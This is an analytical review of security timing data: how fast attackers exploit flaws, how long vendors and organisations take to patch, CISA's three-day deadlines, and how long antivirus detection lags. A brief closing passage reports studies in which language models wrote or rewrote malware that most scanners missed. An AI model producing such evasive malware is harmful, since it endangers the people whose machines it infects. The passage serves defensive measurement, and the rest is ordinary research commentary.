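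Rapid7 also cites the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. The number of flaws with a score of 0.7 or more but no known exploitation fell from 338 in 2024 to 65 in 2025, and Rapid7 concludes that attackers now exploit such flaws almost immediately. But the number of exploited flaws rose only from 71 to 146, so flaws moving into that group can't explain most of the drop of 273. Rapid7 also reports that average EPSS scores for critical flaws dropped significantly over the same period, which alone would reduce the number of flaws scoring 0.7 or more.

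Attackers exploited half of the 52 flaws in the Qualys data before disclosure, one of them 182 days before. If the mean of −1 day covers the same 52 flaws, removing that one flaw would make the mean positive, at about +2.5 days.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the catalog's counts across the whole spread of delays. The percentages below come from those counts.

| CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
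|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1–2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| More than 2 years | 25.8% | 18.6% |

The median delay fell from 120 days to 80 because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller part of the list. The share of flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed, going from 38.0% to 38.6%. Garrity takes the lower median as a sign that attackers are getting faster, but it could have fallen even if they were no quicker, since the number of newly published CVEs grew by 45% in half a year and gave them more young flaws to attack.

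Garrity also counts the flaws that came under attack within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The 2026 count may still grow as evidence comes in. Changes in reporting also affect the catalog. Garrity links much of its growth since 2024 to security firms that began assigning CVE numbers on a large scale to flaws in WordPress plugins (add-ons for a popular website program).

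The four series are good evidence that attackers often exploit a flaw before its patch is released or on the day the flaw becomes public. They are weaker evidence that attackers have kept getting faster, and the one count with a fixed follow-up period has stayed flat.

### Has AI made attackers faster?

AI could help attackers turn a published fix into a working exploit faster, because much of that work is reading code. Language models found fewer than 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). These scores don't measure how many hours an attacker needs to produce an exploit.

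Records of real attacks show less change so far. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Rapid7 attributes the acceleration it reports partly to AI, and also to a growing trade in which some criminals break into networks and sell the access to others.

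If AI had allowed criminals to exploit many more new flaws soon after publication, Garrity's count of about 200 should have risen. It did not, which is evidence against such an increase through June 2026. The count does not show whether attackers now exploit the same flaws sooner, because it would not change if a flaw that once took them three weeks now took two days.

### How long a repair takes

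Vendors seldom publish the date they learn of a flaw, so researchers know more about repair times in open-source projects, which do much of their work in public.

Sridharkumar and colleagues summarise several earlier studies of how long flaws take to fix. Decan and colleagues examined 369 reports of flaws in 269 packages from npm, a large collection of shared JavaScript code, and found a median of 11 days from report to fix. Alfadel and colleagues examined 1,396 reports for 686 Python packages and found that about 41% of the flaws were fixed only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months from the first report. Li and Paxson examined 3,094 flaws and found that 26.4% were still unpatched 30 days after disclosure.

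In the 94 long-delayed cases, the most common causes of delay were late reporting to the national database, developers misjudging how serious or relevant a flaw was, and projects that nobody was actively maintaining. The slowest repairs are therefore often slow for reasons other than difficult programming. In six of the cases, developers released the patch only after disclosure, with a median of 63 days from disclosure to patch and 676 days from report to repair.

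Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 365 exploited flaws whose first dated patch came after disclosure. The median wait from disclosure to patch was 13.3 days, and the middle half of the waits ranged from 5.1 to 42.2 days. These figures exclude flaws that had a patch ready at disclosure, so they don't show the typical wait for all exploited flaws. About 90% of the dated patches in the data come from Red Hat or Microsoft, and smaller vendors may well be slower.

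### The surge of AI-found flaws in 2026

These repair times come mostly from years when people found most of the flaws. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source groups use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger. VulnCheck has followed the ledger closely and critically in a series of posts, including *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, November 2026).

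| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's conclusion, which rests largely on the contrast between the 217 fixes and thousands of findings in the second column. In two months, the models added almost 12,000 candidate flaws, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

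The 217 repaired findings are about 4% of the 5,087 that the ledger marked as disclosed to maintainers. This is a better measure of the repair rate than 0.6%, the share of all 37,966 candidates, because maintainers can only fix what somebody has reported to them and no human had checked most of the candidates. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

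Even 4% probably underestimates the share of flaws that maintainers eventually fix. More than half of the reported findings entered the ledger after early September, so maintainers may not have had time to fix many of them. The ledger also doesn't allow a proper survival curve, because Anthropic didn't update it from May until September and then added a large batch at once.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), published on 30 November, gives a more recent and higher count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, or about 12%. The number of reported flaws had not changed since the beginning of the month, so the increase of 400 in four weeks may partly reflect a different way of counting patches.

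The ledger also omits the flaws that project partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. That number shows how much a well-staffed vendor can repair in a month, but not how long each flaw had gone unfixed.

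### Does AI speed up the fixes as well?

One response to worries about AI-found flaws is to have the same models write patches. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that already sends maintainers a proposed fix with each report. This should help most where writing the patch was the slow part.

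The ledger suggests that checking is often slower. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and Anthropic says human capacity is the bottleneck. Someone in each project then has to judge the report again. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner did not describe real vulnerabilities. Proposed patches also need review, because they can introduce new bugs. Bilge and Dumitras cite an older study in which more than 10% of security patches had bugs of their own.

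Repairs seem to go faster when the organisation that finds the flaws also controls the code. Anthropic reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, compared with the 629 confirmed patches in other people's projects. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because an "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability in a public program. Microsoft's October total fits the pattern, though. AI-written fixes therefore do little for a project with no active maintainer, and the lack of a maintainer was already a common cause of long delays.

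Project maintainers may soon have less time to fix flaws. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027, EconoTimes reports. If this means details become public 30 days after a report, the median npm project in Decan's study would have had a patch in time, but many of the Python projects would not. Users and attackers would then learn about those flaws before a patch was available.

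### How many of the flaws do attackers use?

A second reply is that attackers ignore nearly all published flaws. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones was 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Garrity writes that it had fallen from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The share was similar for flaws found by AI, with 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, known to have been exploited. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knew of attacks on two of them.

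In the first half of 2026, published flaws increased by 45% over the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws increased by 10%. This is good evidence that a doubling of published flaws doesn't immediately double the number of attacks. But a low ratio of exploited to published flaws can hide growth in the number exploited, and defenders had to deal with that 10% increase.

The ratio also compares two different sets of flaws. Many of the newly exploited flaws in the numerator became public in earlier years, while attackers have had little time to exploit the newly published flaws in the denominator. Of the flaws added to VulnCheck's list in 2025, 36% had been public for more than a year. The 1.3% rate for flaws found by AI, mostly in the past few months, is therefore a minimum, and a fair comparison with older flaws will need at least another year of data.

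## Software flaws: how long fixes take to reach machines

Once a patch is out, a large organisation may have thousands of computers to install it on. The most widely cited measurements of how long that takes come from Verizon, a US telecoms firm that publishes a yearly study of computer break-ins, and Qualys, which scans its customers' machines for known flaws. Qualys supplied much of Verizon's data on patching. It also sells products that install patches automatically, so it profits when customers decide that patching by hand is too slow.

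### How many flaws organisations finish patching

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* covers October 2024 to November 2025. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, supplied records of more than 31,000 security incidents, of which over 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw, which they did in 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen or guessed passwords and other credentials.

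The patching figures come from separate records, which track flaws on machines rather than break-ins. They cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, and include only flaws in CISA's KEV catalog. The last row of the table comes from CISO Platform.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KEV flaws that organisations fully remediated | 38% | 26% |
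| Median time to full remediation | 32 days | 43 days |
| KEV flaws the median organisation had to patch | 11 | 16 |

Besides the 26% of flaws that they fully remediated in 2025, organisations partly remediated another 58% and left 16% untouched, Blizine (2026) reports. These categories imply that Verizon counts each flaw separately at each organisation, and counts it as fully remediated only when every affected machine is safe. An organisation that has patched 999 of its 1,000 affected machines would therefore be in the same category as one that has patched a single machine.

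A measure like this depends heavily on how many machines have each flaw. Suppose each machine has a 91% chance of getting its patch within a year, independently of the others. An organisation would fully patch 39% of its flaws within the year if each affected 10 machines (0.91¹⁰), but only 27% if each affected 14. The share could fall by as much as Verizon reports even if no machine waited longer for its patch. In practice, one tool often patches many machines at once, so their chances are not independent and the effect is probably smaller.

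The 43-day median presumably covers only the 26% of 2025 cases that organisations finished fixing, which makes the delay look shorter than it was. The other 74% were unfinished, so the middle case of the whole set had no completion date.

### The survival curve

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) includes cases that are still open. It follows 1.01 billion "instances", each a single KEV flaw on a single machine, over four years, each running from November to October. It counts the days for each instance from when CISA listed the flaw. The table gives the share still open.

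| Days since KEV listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Customers patched faster in 2024 than in any other year, then slowed to about their 2023 pace in 2025. The 2022 figures are hard to compare with the rest because the catalog had just opened and already contained hundreds of old flaws.

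Instances that customers patched before the listing count as closed on day 0. Their share fell from 16.6% in 2024 to 12.1% in 2025, which raises the whole 2025 curve a little but explains only a small part of the change. Among instances open on day 0, the share still open on day 28 also rose, from 34% in 2024 to 41% in 2025.

The 9% at the end of the 2025 curve amounts to about 47 million instances. Qualys thinks normal patching will never reach them, because the share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364. But Qualys published the analysis in May 2026, when flaws listed after May 2025 had not yet been in the catalog for 364 days. It says this short follow-up can make the late figures look slightly better than they are.

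The published counts suggest an error in the other direction. For 2025, 47.3 million instances were open on day 364 and 47.1 million were open when observation ended. For 2024, the figures were 15.1 million and 10.7 million. The two 2025 figures would be nearly equal if Qualys had counted instances as open on day 364 because they were open when last seen, perhaps after only a few months. That would make the tail too high and too flat. The 28-day figures are much more reliable, since short follow-up can affect only flaws listed in the last few weeks of the data.

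### Nine days or 43 days

Qualys also reports a median of 9 days from detection to closure, the same in 2025 as in 2024. Verizon's median is longer, at 43 days, but it counts something different.

| Median for 2025 | What counts as a case | Start | Open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days (Verizon) | One flaw at one organisation, closed with the last machine | Not given in the summary | Presumably left out |
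| 9 days (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine | First detection on that machine | Left out |
| 13 days (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine | KEV listing | Left out |
| About 17 days (read from the curve) | One flaw on one machine | KEV listing | Included |

Suppose a company has the same flaw on 100 machines. It patches 60 of them on day 9, another 35 on day 20 and the last five on day 43. Qualys would record 100 cases with a median of 9 days, and Verizon would record one case of 43 days. If the company forgets one machine, Qualys's median is still 9 days, while Verizon would count the flaw as partly remediated and leave it out of its median. Neither median would change much, although an attacker could still get in through the forgotten machine.

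The last row of the table is an estimate that assumes customers closed a constant fraction of the open instances each day between day 7 and day 28. The same method gives about 12 days for 2024, so if instances still open are included, the typical instance took longer to close in 2025 than in 2024.

Qualys claims that teams worked as fast as before but had more to do, because the median fix time held steady at 9 days and the average fell from 32.0 to 23.6 days. Both figures leave out instances that were still open, of which there were 10.7 million for 2024 and 47.1 million for 2025. This weakens the claim, since the average could have fallen even if nobody patched faster.

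### What holds up the patching

Qualys mainly blames the workload, which grew from 68.7 million instances in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025. It is unclear how much the workload grew at each organisation. The main part of the Qualys report attributes the growth partly to covering more organisations, but the appendix calls that increase modest and attributes most of the growth to more flaws and machines at each one. In Verizon's data, the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11 a year earlier. That is a rise of 45%, in a year when Qualys's instances rose by 78%.

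The number of instances closed is also a poor measure of work. Sending one Windows update to 10,000 laptops closes 10,000 instances, but may take less effort than arranging an hour's outage for a single payment server.

A heavier workload alone doesn't explain the timing either. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of instances rose by 145%, yet the share still open on day 28 fell from 34.8% to 27.0%. The next rise was smaller, but the share went back up. Patching teams may have reached their capacity in 2025, but a change in the mix of machines or flaws could have produced the same pattern. Most of the increase in detections came before the surge of AI-found flaws in 2026, so AI can't be the main reason for it, although Blizine's account suggests that AI-assisted bug hunting likely drove the increase.

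Flaws take longer to fix on machines where patches require testing and downtime. Among 52 heavily exploited flaws that Qualys examined separately, the median time to close was consistently under 14 days on laptops and other endpoints, where automatic updates are common. It was 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, which runs network equipment, and 125 days for one in Oracle's WebLogic, which runs business applications. Administrators of such systems usually have to test the patch, get approval and wait for an agreed period when the system may go offline.

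Tenable, a competitor of Qualys, found a similar gap. Half of the flaws are fixed within 36 days on Windows systems and within 369 days on network appliances, according to its *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders*. A company's overall average therefore depends on how many laptops it has, and can look good while its firewalls go unpatched for a year.

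Unmanaged devices can leave a flaw open long after most machines are fixed. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a popular toolkit for Java programs, the median time to fix was 49 days, but the average was 266 days. Qualys attributes such gaps to forgotten servers, remote laptops and equipment that staff set up without telling the IT department, but it does not measure how much each contributes.

### Does human-run patching have a speed limit?

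According to Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Verizon's full report suggests that these data may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching. The term refers to a limit on how fast an organisation can patch, however much it spends, when people have to sort the flaws, approve the changes and wait for change windows.

The best evidence is the share of instances still open seven days after detection, which was 62.1%, 63.5%, 58.3% and 60.2% in the four years. It changed little, although companies bought new tools and faced new rules during that period. Qualys concludes that most instances in every new batch will still be open after the first week unless companies automate the work.

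However, a steady average is weak evidence of a limit. The fastest organisations would show where a limit lies, but Qualys's figures combine all its customers. Abbasi writes that a minority of organisations consistently do better than the curve, partly because they start patching before CISA lists a flaw. The seven-day share might also be steady because many companies choose to patch once a month, a policy they could change.

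The share of flaws still open on day 28, a later point on the curve, did fall by almost 18 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, though part of that reflects the catalog's unusual first year. Tenable's half-lives also differ by a factor of ten between kinds of machine. A single limit on human work would not explain that difference, but differences in the cost of taking machines offline would. The data are better read as the usual pace of current procedures on the current mix of machines than as a limit on human work.

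Automation probably helps most where a failed update does little damage, as on laptops. It can't remove the need to take a server offline for patching, although an organisation can block attack traffic or isolate the machine until then. Verizon and Qualys share data but draw different conclusions from it. Qualys calls for a new kind of automated operation, which it sells, while Verizon recommends "Refinement, not revolution" in its summary.

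### From a Linux fix to an Android phone

Phones have a longer supply chain, and the people who write a fix often don't control the devices that need it. Android uses a modified Linux kernel. According to *Aftershock* (2026), Google merges Linux's long-term support releases, which developers keep repairing for years, with its own changes to make the Android Common Kernels. Phone makers then build their own versions and send them out as updates. Attackers can study the public fix before phones receive it.

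*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) measured part of that wait. It compared the date when developers added a fix to Linux with the date when Google listed the flaw in an Android security bulletin, its regular notice of patched flaws. Of the 210 kernel patches in the bulletins, 144 could be traced through their references. The mean gap was about 325 days for the Linux fixes and shorter for fixes from Qualcomm, which makes chips for many Android phones. All but one of the Linux and Qualcomm fixes came before the bulletin.

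The delay was longer than 325 days for many phones, because the maker still had to ship an update after the bulletin and the owner had to install it. A few phones may have received the fix earlier as part of a routine kernel update. The figures come from bulletins published before mid-2019, so they can't be used to estimate the delay for phones sold today.

### A three-day deadline for US agencies

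CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive issued on 10 June, requires US civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. It does not apply to national security systems or to some military and intelligence systems. One reason CISA gives for the order is that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

The deadline depends on four questions:

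- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or total control of the machine?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations of answers:

| Machine and flaw | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
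|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, in KEV | 14 days | 3 days + triage | 3 days | 3 days + triage |
| Exposed, not in KEV | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not exposed, in KEV | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + triage |
| Not exposed, not in KEV | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

"Triage" here means a forensic check for signs of a break-in, which is needed because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Under CISA's guidance, as summarised by Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, an agency should collect evidence from the machine and then patch it, both within 24 hours of a KEV listing. A report on the findings should follow within 72 hours.

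Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the order, to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, is making matching rules mandatory from the same date for cloud providers that sell to the government.

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that Beardsley, the former head of the KEV catalog, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and told followers he was "dubious" about more than a hundred agencies meeting them. CISA replies that agencies can free up time by postponing less urgent work. At one large agency it analysed, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

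Tenable reports that 83% of exploited flaws give total control, and concludes that agencies should treat forensic triage as routine. CISA's 1% is consistent with this because it is a share of all the flaws at one agency, most of which nobody has exploited. The type of machine may be a greater difficulty, since the three-day group includes many flaws in internet-facing firewalls and other network appliances, which are among the slowest machines to patch. In Qualys's data, 68% of KEV instances were still open a week after listing in 2025. That figure includes internal machines with longer deadlines under the directive, so it doesn't predict how often agencies will be late.

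Agencies also lack some of the information they need. CISA says it publishes the KEV status, automation and impact of every flaw with a CVE number. Garrity counts such ratings for only 45.8% of these flaws in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, which leaves agencies to judge the rest by hand. His employer, VulnCheck, sells ratings that cover 90%.

The law firm Wiley Rein describes the deadlines as "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also objects that the guidance does not address flaws without a patch, or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. The second gap matters because CISA often lists flaws late or not at all.

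Unlisted flaws have deadlines too, so the gap in the table is narrower than the objection suggests. If an automatable flaw gives attackers total control of an exposed machine, the agency has three days to fix it whether or not CISA has listed it, and a listing adds only the forensic check. If attackers can't automate a similar flaw, the agency has 14 days, or three once CISA lists it. A listing matters more on internal machines. For an automatable flaw that gives total control, it cuts the deadline from 60 days to three. For a flaw that attackers can't automate, the agency can wait for the next scheduled upgrade, however far off, unless CISA lists the flaw, which sets a limit of 14 days.

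There are no compliance figures yet because the deadlines have not taken effect. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that the 2021 directive that created the KEV catalog required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline. An agency can also get a longer deadline by taking a machine off the internet. That reduces the danger, but future compliance rates would then overstate how many machines have the patch.

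## Malware: how long detection takes to catch up

Antivirus software that recognises a malicious file can stop an attack on an unpatched computer. Antivirus firms can also update customers' machines without anyone approving a change or restarting a server. The Chinese antivirus company Antiy released 84 updates in one week of July, about 12 a day, with 63,160 new detection rules (Antiy, 2023). With updates that frequent, distribution takes hours, and most of the delay comes from finding a new file and recognising it as malicious.

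### From a new file to a detection

An antivirus firm needs a copy of the malware before it can write a signature. Copies come from customers, honeypots and VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and have dozens of antivirus engines scan it. An analyst or a program then decides whether the file is harmful, picks out a sequence of bytes that identifies it, and checks that harmless programs don't contain the same sequence. Customers are protected once their software downloads the signature.

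An attacker can defeat a signature by changing a program's bytes without changing what it does. *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, 2020) describes how antivirus firms responded. They added heuristics, rules of thumb such as treating any file that hides its own code as suspect, and later machine-learning models, which may judge a file by how often certain instructions appear in it. Both can catch a file that nobody has seen before, so the delay can be zero, but they also raise more false alarms.

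Behavioural detection monitors a program while it runs and stops it if it does something suspicious. With a cloud lookup, the installed product checks a file with the vendor's servers, so a new detection protects every connected customer without an update.

These methods make "lag" ambiguous. A product might miss a file in a scan, block it two seconds after it starts running, and receive a signature for it three days later. Its lag is either two seconds or three days, depending on whether the tester counts the block or the signature.

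### Measurements from 2010 to 2020

Security companies made most of the early measurements, usually to sell something other than antivirus software. The Register (2010) reported a test by Cyveillance, and Imperva published *Assessing the Effectiveness of Antivirus Solutions* (2012). *AV alone is not enough to protect PC from zero-day malware* (Paganini, 2014) reports Lastline's results, and *Antivirus software is falling behind the bad guys* (TechCentral.ie, 2015) reports Damballa's. Botacin and colleagues, who work at Brazilian universities, collected their files in 2017 and 2018.

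| Study | Files | Scanned with | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyveillance | 1,708 | Commercial products | Under 19% on day one, 61.7% after 30 days |
| Imperva | More than 80 | Engines on VirusTotal | Under 5% at first; some vendors took up to four weeks |
| Lastline | Hundreds of thousands over a year | 47 engines on VirusTotal | By 51% of engines on day 0, 61% after two weeks |
| Damballa | Tens of thousands that companies sent in and its own scanner flagged | Four widely used products | 30% in the first hour, 66% after a day, 72% after a week, 93% after a month, all after six months |
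| Botacin and colleagues | Windows programs new to VirusTotal | All engines on VirusTotal | Under 50% on day 0, 100% on day 29 |

Lastline reports the share of engines that detect a new file, while Botacin and colleagues report the share of files that at least one engine detects. If 20 of 40 engines detected every new file and the other 20 detected none, the first measure would be 50% and the second 100%.

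Lastline also found that when no engine detected a file on the first day, one did so after an average of two days. Most engines missed the hardest 1% of files for months, and some of those files were never detected. Vendors can be slow to add detection even when they have a copy of the malware. *Vendors’ reaction to undetected malware samples* describes a test after which AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, sent vendors the files they had missed. A hundred days later, six vendors had added detection for only about 90% of them.

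The 30-day "opportunity window" in Botacin and colleagues' study is partly a product of its design. They followed each file for 30 days but plotted detection over time only for files that engines detected on the last day, so the curve had to end at 100%. In the worldwide sample, engines detected 55% of these files within four days and about 65% by day 23, leaving more than a third for the final week. This selection alone would produce such a jump if detections come and go. For example, if engines detected every file on a random two thirds of days, choosing the files detected on the last day (day 29) would give about 67% on every earlier day and 100% at the end. Without this selection, average detection rates rose by no more than about 10 percentage points over the 30 days.

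For more than half of the files, at least one engine stopped detecting the file, because vendors withdraw signatures and adjust heuristics. In the worldwide sample, the overall detection rate fell by four percentage points between day 11 and day 12. More than 90% of the affected files were being detected again by the end. A survival curve that counts only each file's first detection would miss these lapses, which expose customers again.

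### Why the figures disagree

The choice of files can change a test's result more than the choice of products. *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products* (Algaith, Gashi and colleagues, 2016) tested nine installed products on 3,605 malicious files collected with honeypots in November and December 2013, during the year that Lastline studied. Each product detected at least 94% of the files on the first scan. The honeypots imitated computers with known flaws, so they probably caught a lot of malware that had been circulating for some time.

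Palo Alto Networks started with 26,000 files that antivirus products had missed. iTnews' *Antivirus apps knocked in malware report* reports that detection took an average of 20 days for malware from the web and five days for malware from email. These averages exclude malware that the products caught immediately, so they don't describe new malware in general.

Detection also depends on how attackers spread malware. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that antivirus engines detected malware attached to malicious mass emails about 22% of the time on the first day. Some attackers may check their files before using them. Cisco Talos suspects that attackers could be among those who upload espionage malware to VirusTotal before anyone has publicly identified the campaign. Botacin and colleagues found lower detection rates for malware from Brazil than for the worldwide sample. Three quarters of the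 Brazilian files were banking malware, which engines often miss.

Cyveillance kept only files that at least three antivirus companies detected, according to Randy Abrams of the antivirus firm ESET in iTnews' *Antivirus programs only detect 18% of zero-day malware*. This rule excludes malware that few products detect, which makes the later detection rate too high. It can also include harmless files that three products flagged by mistake, which makes products that correctly ignore those files look slow.

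Damballa, Lastline and most of the other companies behind these studies sold products that promised to catch what antivirus software missed. ESET sold antivirus software, so it had no commercial reason to concede a low detection rate. But David Harley, a researcher there, told Krebs on Security (2010) that an initial rate of 50 to 60% "sounds realistic to me". Lastline found a similar rate, 51%, so about half is a more credible first-day figure for that period than Imperva's 5%.

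### Problems with VirusTotal

By 2025 VirusTotal ran 76 engines from 72 vendors, according to *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025). It is the cheapest way to test many products on many files, but VirusTotal (2007) advised against such comparisons because it runs command-line versions, which lack some of the behavioural protection in the installed products. It also mixes desktop products with ones for company networks, which may be set to flag files more readily.

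Uploading a file to VirusTotal can shorten the delay a researcher is trying to measure, because the service forwards malware to the vendors that missed it. Malware that nobody uploads may go undetected for longer. The engines' verdicts also aren't independent. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes an earlier study that rescanned 14,000 files every day for over a year. That study found five groups of engines that tended to change their verdicts at similar times, and some engines that changed their verdicts to match those of other vendors. A sudden rise in the share of engines detecting a file may therefore start with one firm's work.

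In a VirusTotal study, the security company Carbon Black ran 84 new files through 43 products, HITB's *Study* reports. A product that hadn't detected a file within six days of another firm's first detection probably still missed it after 30 days. The study led to a public dispute, in which Harley called its conclusions potentially misleading.

In *Anti-virus*, Harley (2013) sets out his objections to this kind of test in more detail, responding to a study of 82 files that was apparently Imperva's. He argues that nobody had verified the files as malicious, and that some products recognise a file when a user opens it but not in the kind of scan VirusTotal runs. He also objects that 82 files are too few when laboratories receive hundreds of thousands a day.

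A random sample of 82 files is large enough for a rough estimate, however many new files appear each day. If the true detection rate is 50%, the result will usually be within about 11 percentage points of it. But the sample was not random, which is a bigger problem than its size. Carbon Black's six-day rule also conflicts with Damballa's results. Of the files that products in Damballa's study still missed after a week, they detected three quarters by the end of the month. Damballa may have counted a file as detected as soon as any of its four products detected it, which would explain some of the difference.

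Algaith and colleagues tested Harley's point about installed products by sending the same files every day to nine vendors' engines on VirusTotal and to the same vendors' full products. Seven of the nine did better on VirusTotal, but the overall difference was small. The engines on VirusTotal made detections in 98.7% of scans, and the full products in 98.5%.

Some vendors' full products detected files up to 23 days later than their engines on VirusTotal did. The study suggests that vendors may test new signatures on VirusTotal first, to find false alarms before customers do. But only 26 delays exceeded ten days, and 25 of them came from one vendor, McAfee. AVG's full product, by contrast, detected 60 files that its VirusTotal engine never did.

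When Botacin and colleagues repeated part of their work with three installed products, detection rates were slightly higher than on VirusTotal. For ordinary file scans, the average difference between installed products and VirusTotal seems small and can favour either. Algaith and colleagues don't report running the malware, which is when behavioural protection would take effect. AV-Comparatives, in its Malware Protection Test, runs the files that a product fails to detect in earlier scans. It counts a miss only if the product neither prevents the malware's changes nor reverses them within a set time.

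### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

None of the recent measurements is comparable with the older ones, and those of AI-written malware don't include a delay. The closest match is a 2026 analysis by OPSWAT, which sells a scanner that doesn't rely on known patterns. In that analysis of more than a million file detections, traditional antivirus engines lagged by a median of 2.0 days and a mean of 3.0, with a maximum of 26.7. They detected only 3.7% of the new threats within 24 hours.

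That percentage is far below Lastline's 51%, most likely because OPSWAT selected files that the engines had missed at first. OPSWAT also appears to measure the delay from when its own scanner detects the file, which may be some time after the attacker released it. The average would exclude any file that the engines never detected, because it would have no delay to measure.

Independent research still finds that detection improves for weeks. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) followed files for 90 days and found that most of the improvement came in the first 30. *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of files for training malware detectors, used VirusTotal results collected at least 90 days after the first query because verdicts can change.

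Tests of installed products give much shorter times because they measure how quickly a product reacts on one computer. In AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026), products took an average of 2.11 seconds to deal with a threat. In AVLab's *Recent Results in March 2026* (2026), Bitdefender and ESET blocked all 421 malicious files, and Avast's free product blocked 420. A product that blocks everything on the day of the test may still have missed some of the same files a week earlier.

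AV-Comparatives (2026) tested 14 consumer products on 7,579 files from 126 hacking groups, many of which specialise in espionage, and retested them after vendors had released updates. The groups were all publicly documented, so vendors could study them before the first test, and the results can't show how long products took to catch up when the malware was new.

AI could lengthen the delay by making it easy to produce many versions of a program, each needing a new signature unless a more general method catches it. *MalGEN* (2025) had several language models write malware and uploaded the results to VirusTotal, where most of the files were flagged by zero to five of more than 75 engines. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used a language model to rewrite existing malware and measured how many engines still detected it.

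The studies show that AI-written code can evade many scanners at first, but neither gives the number of days until the engines caught up, which would require scanning the same files repeatedly. *LLMalMorph* also recorded hours of human debugging, so producing variants wasn't fully automatic, and *MalGEN* used some small models much weaker than those available now.

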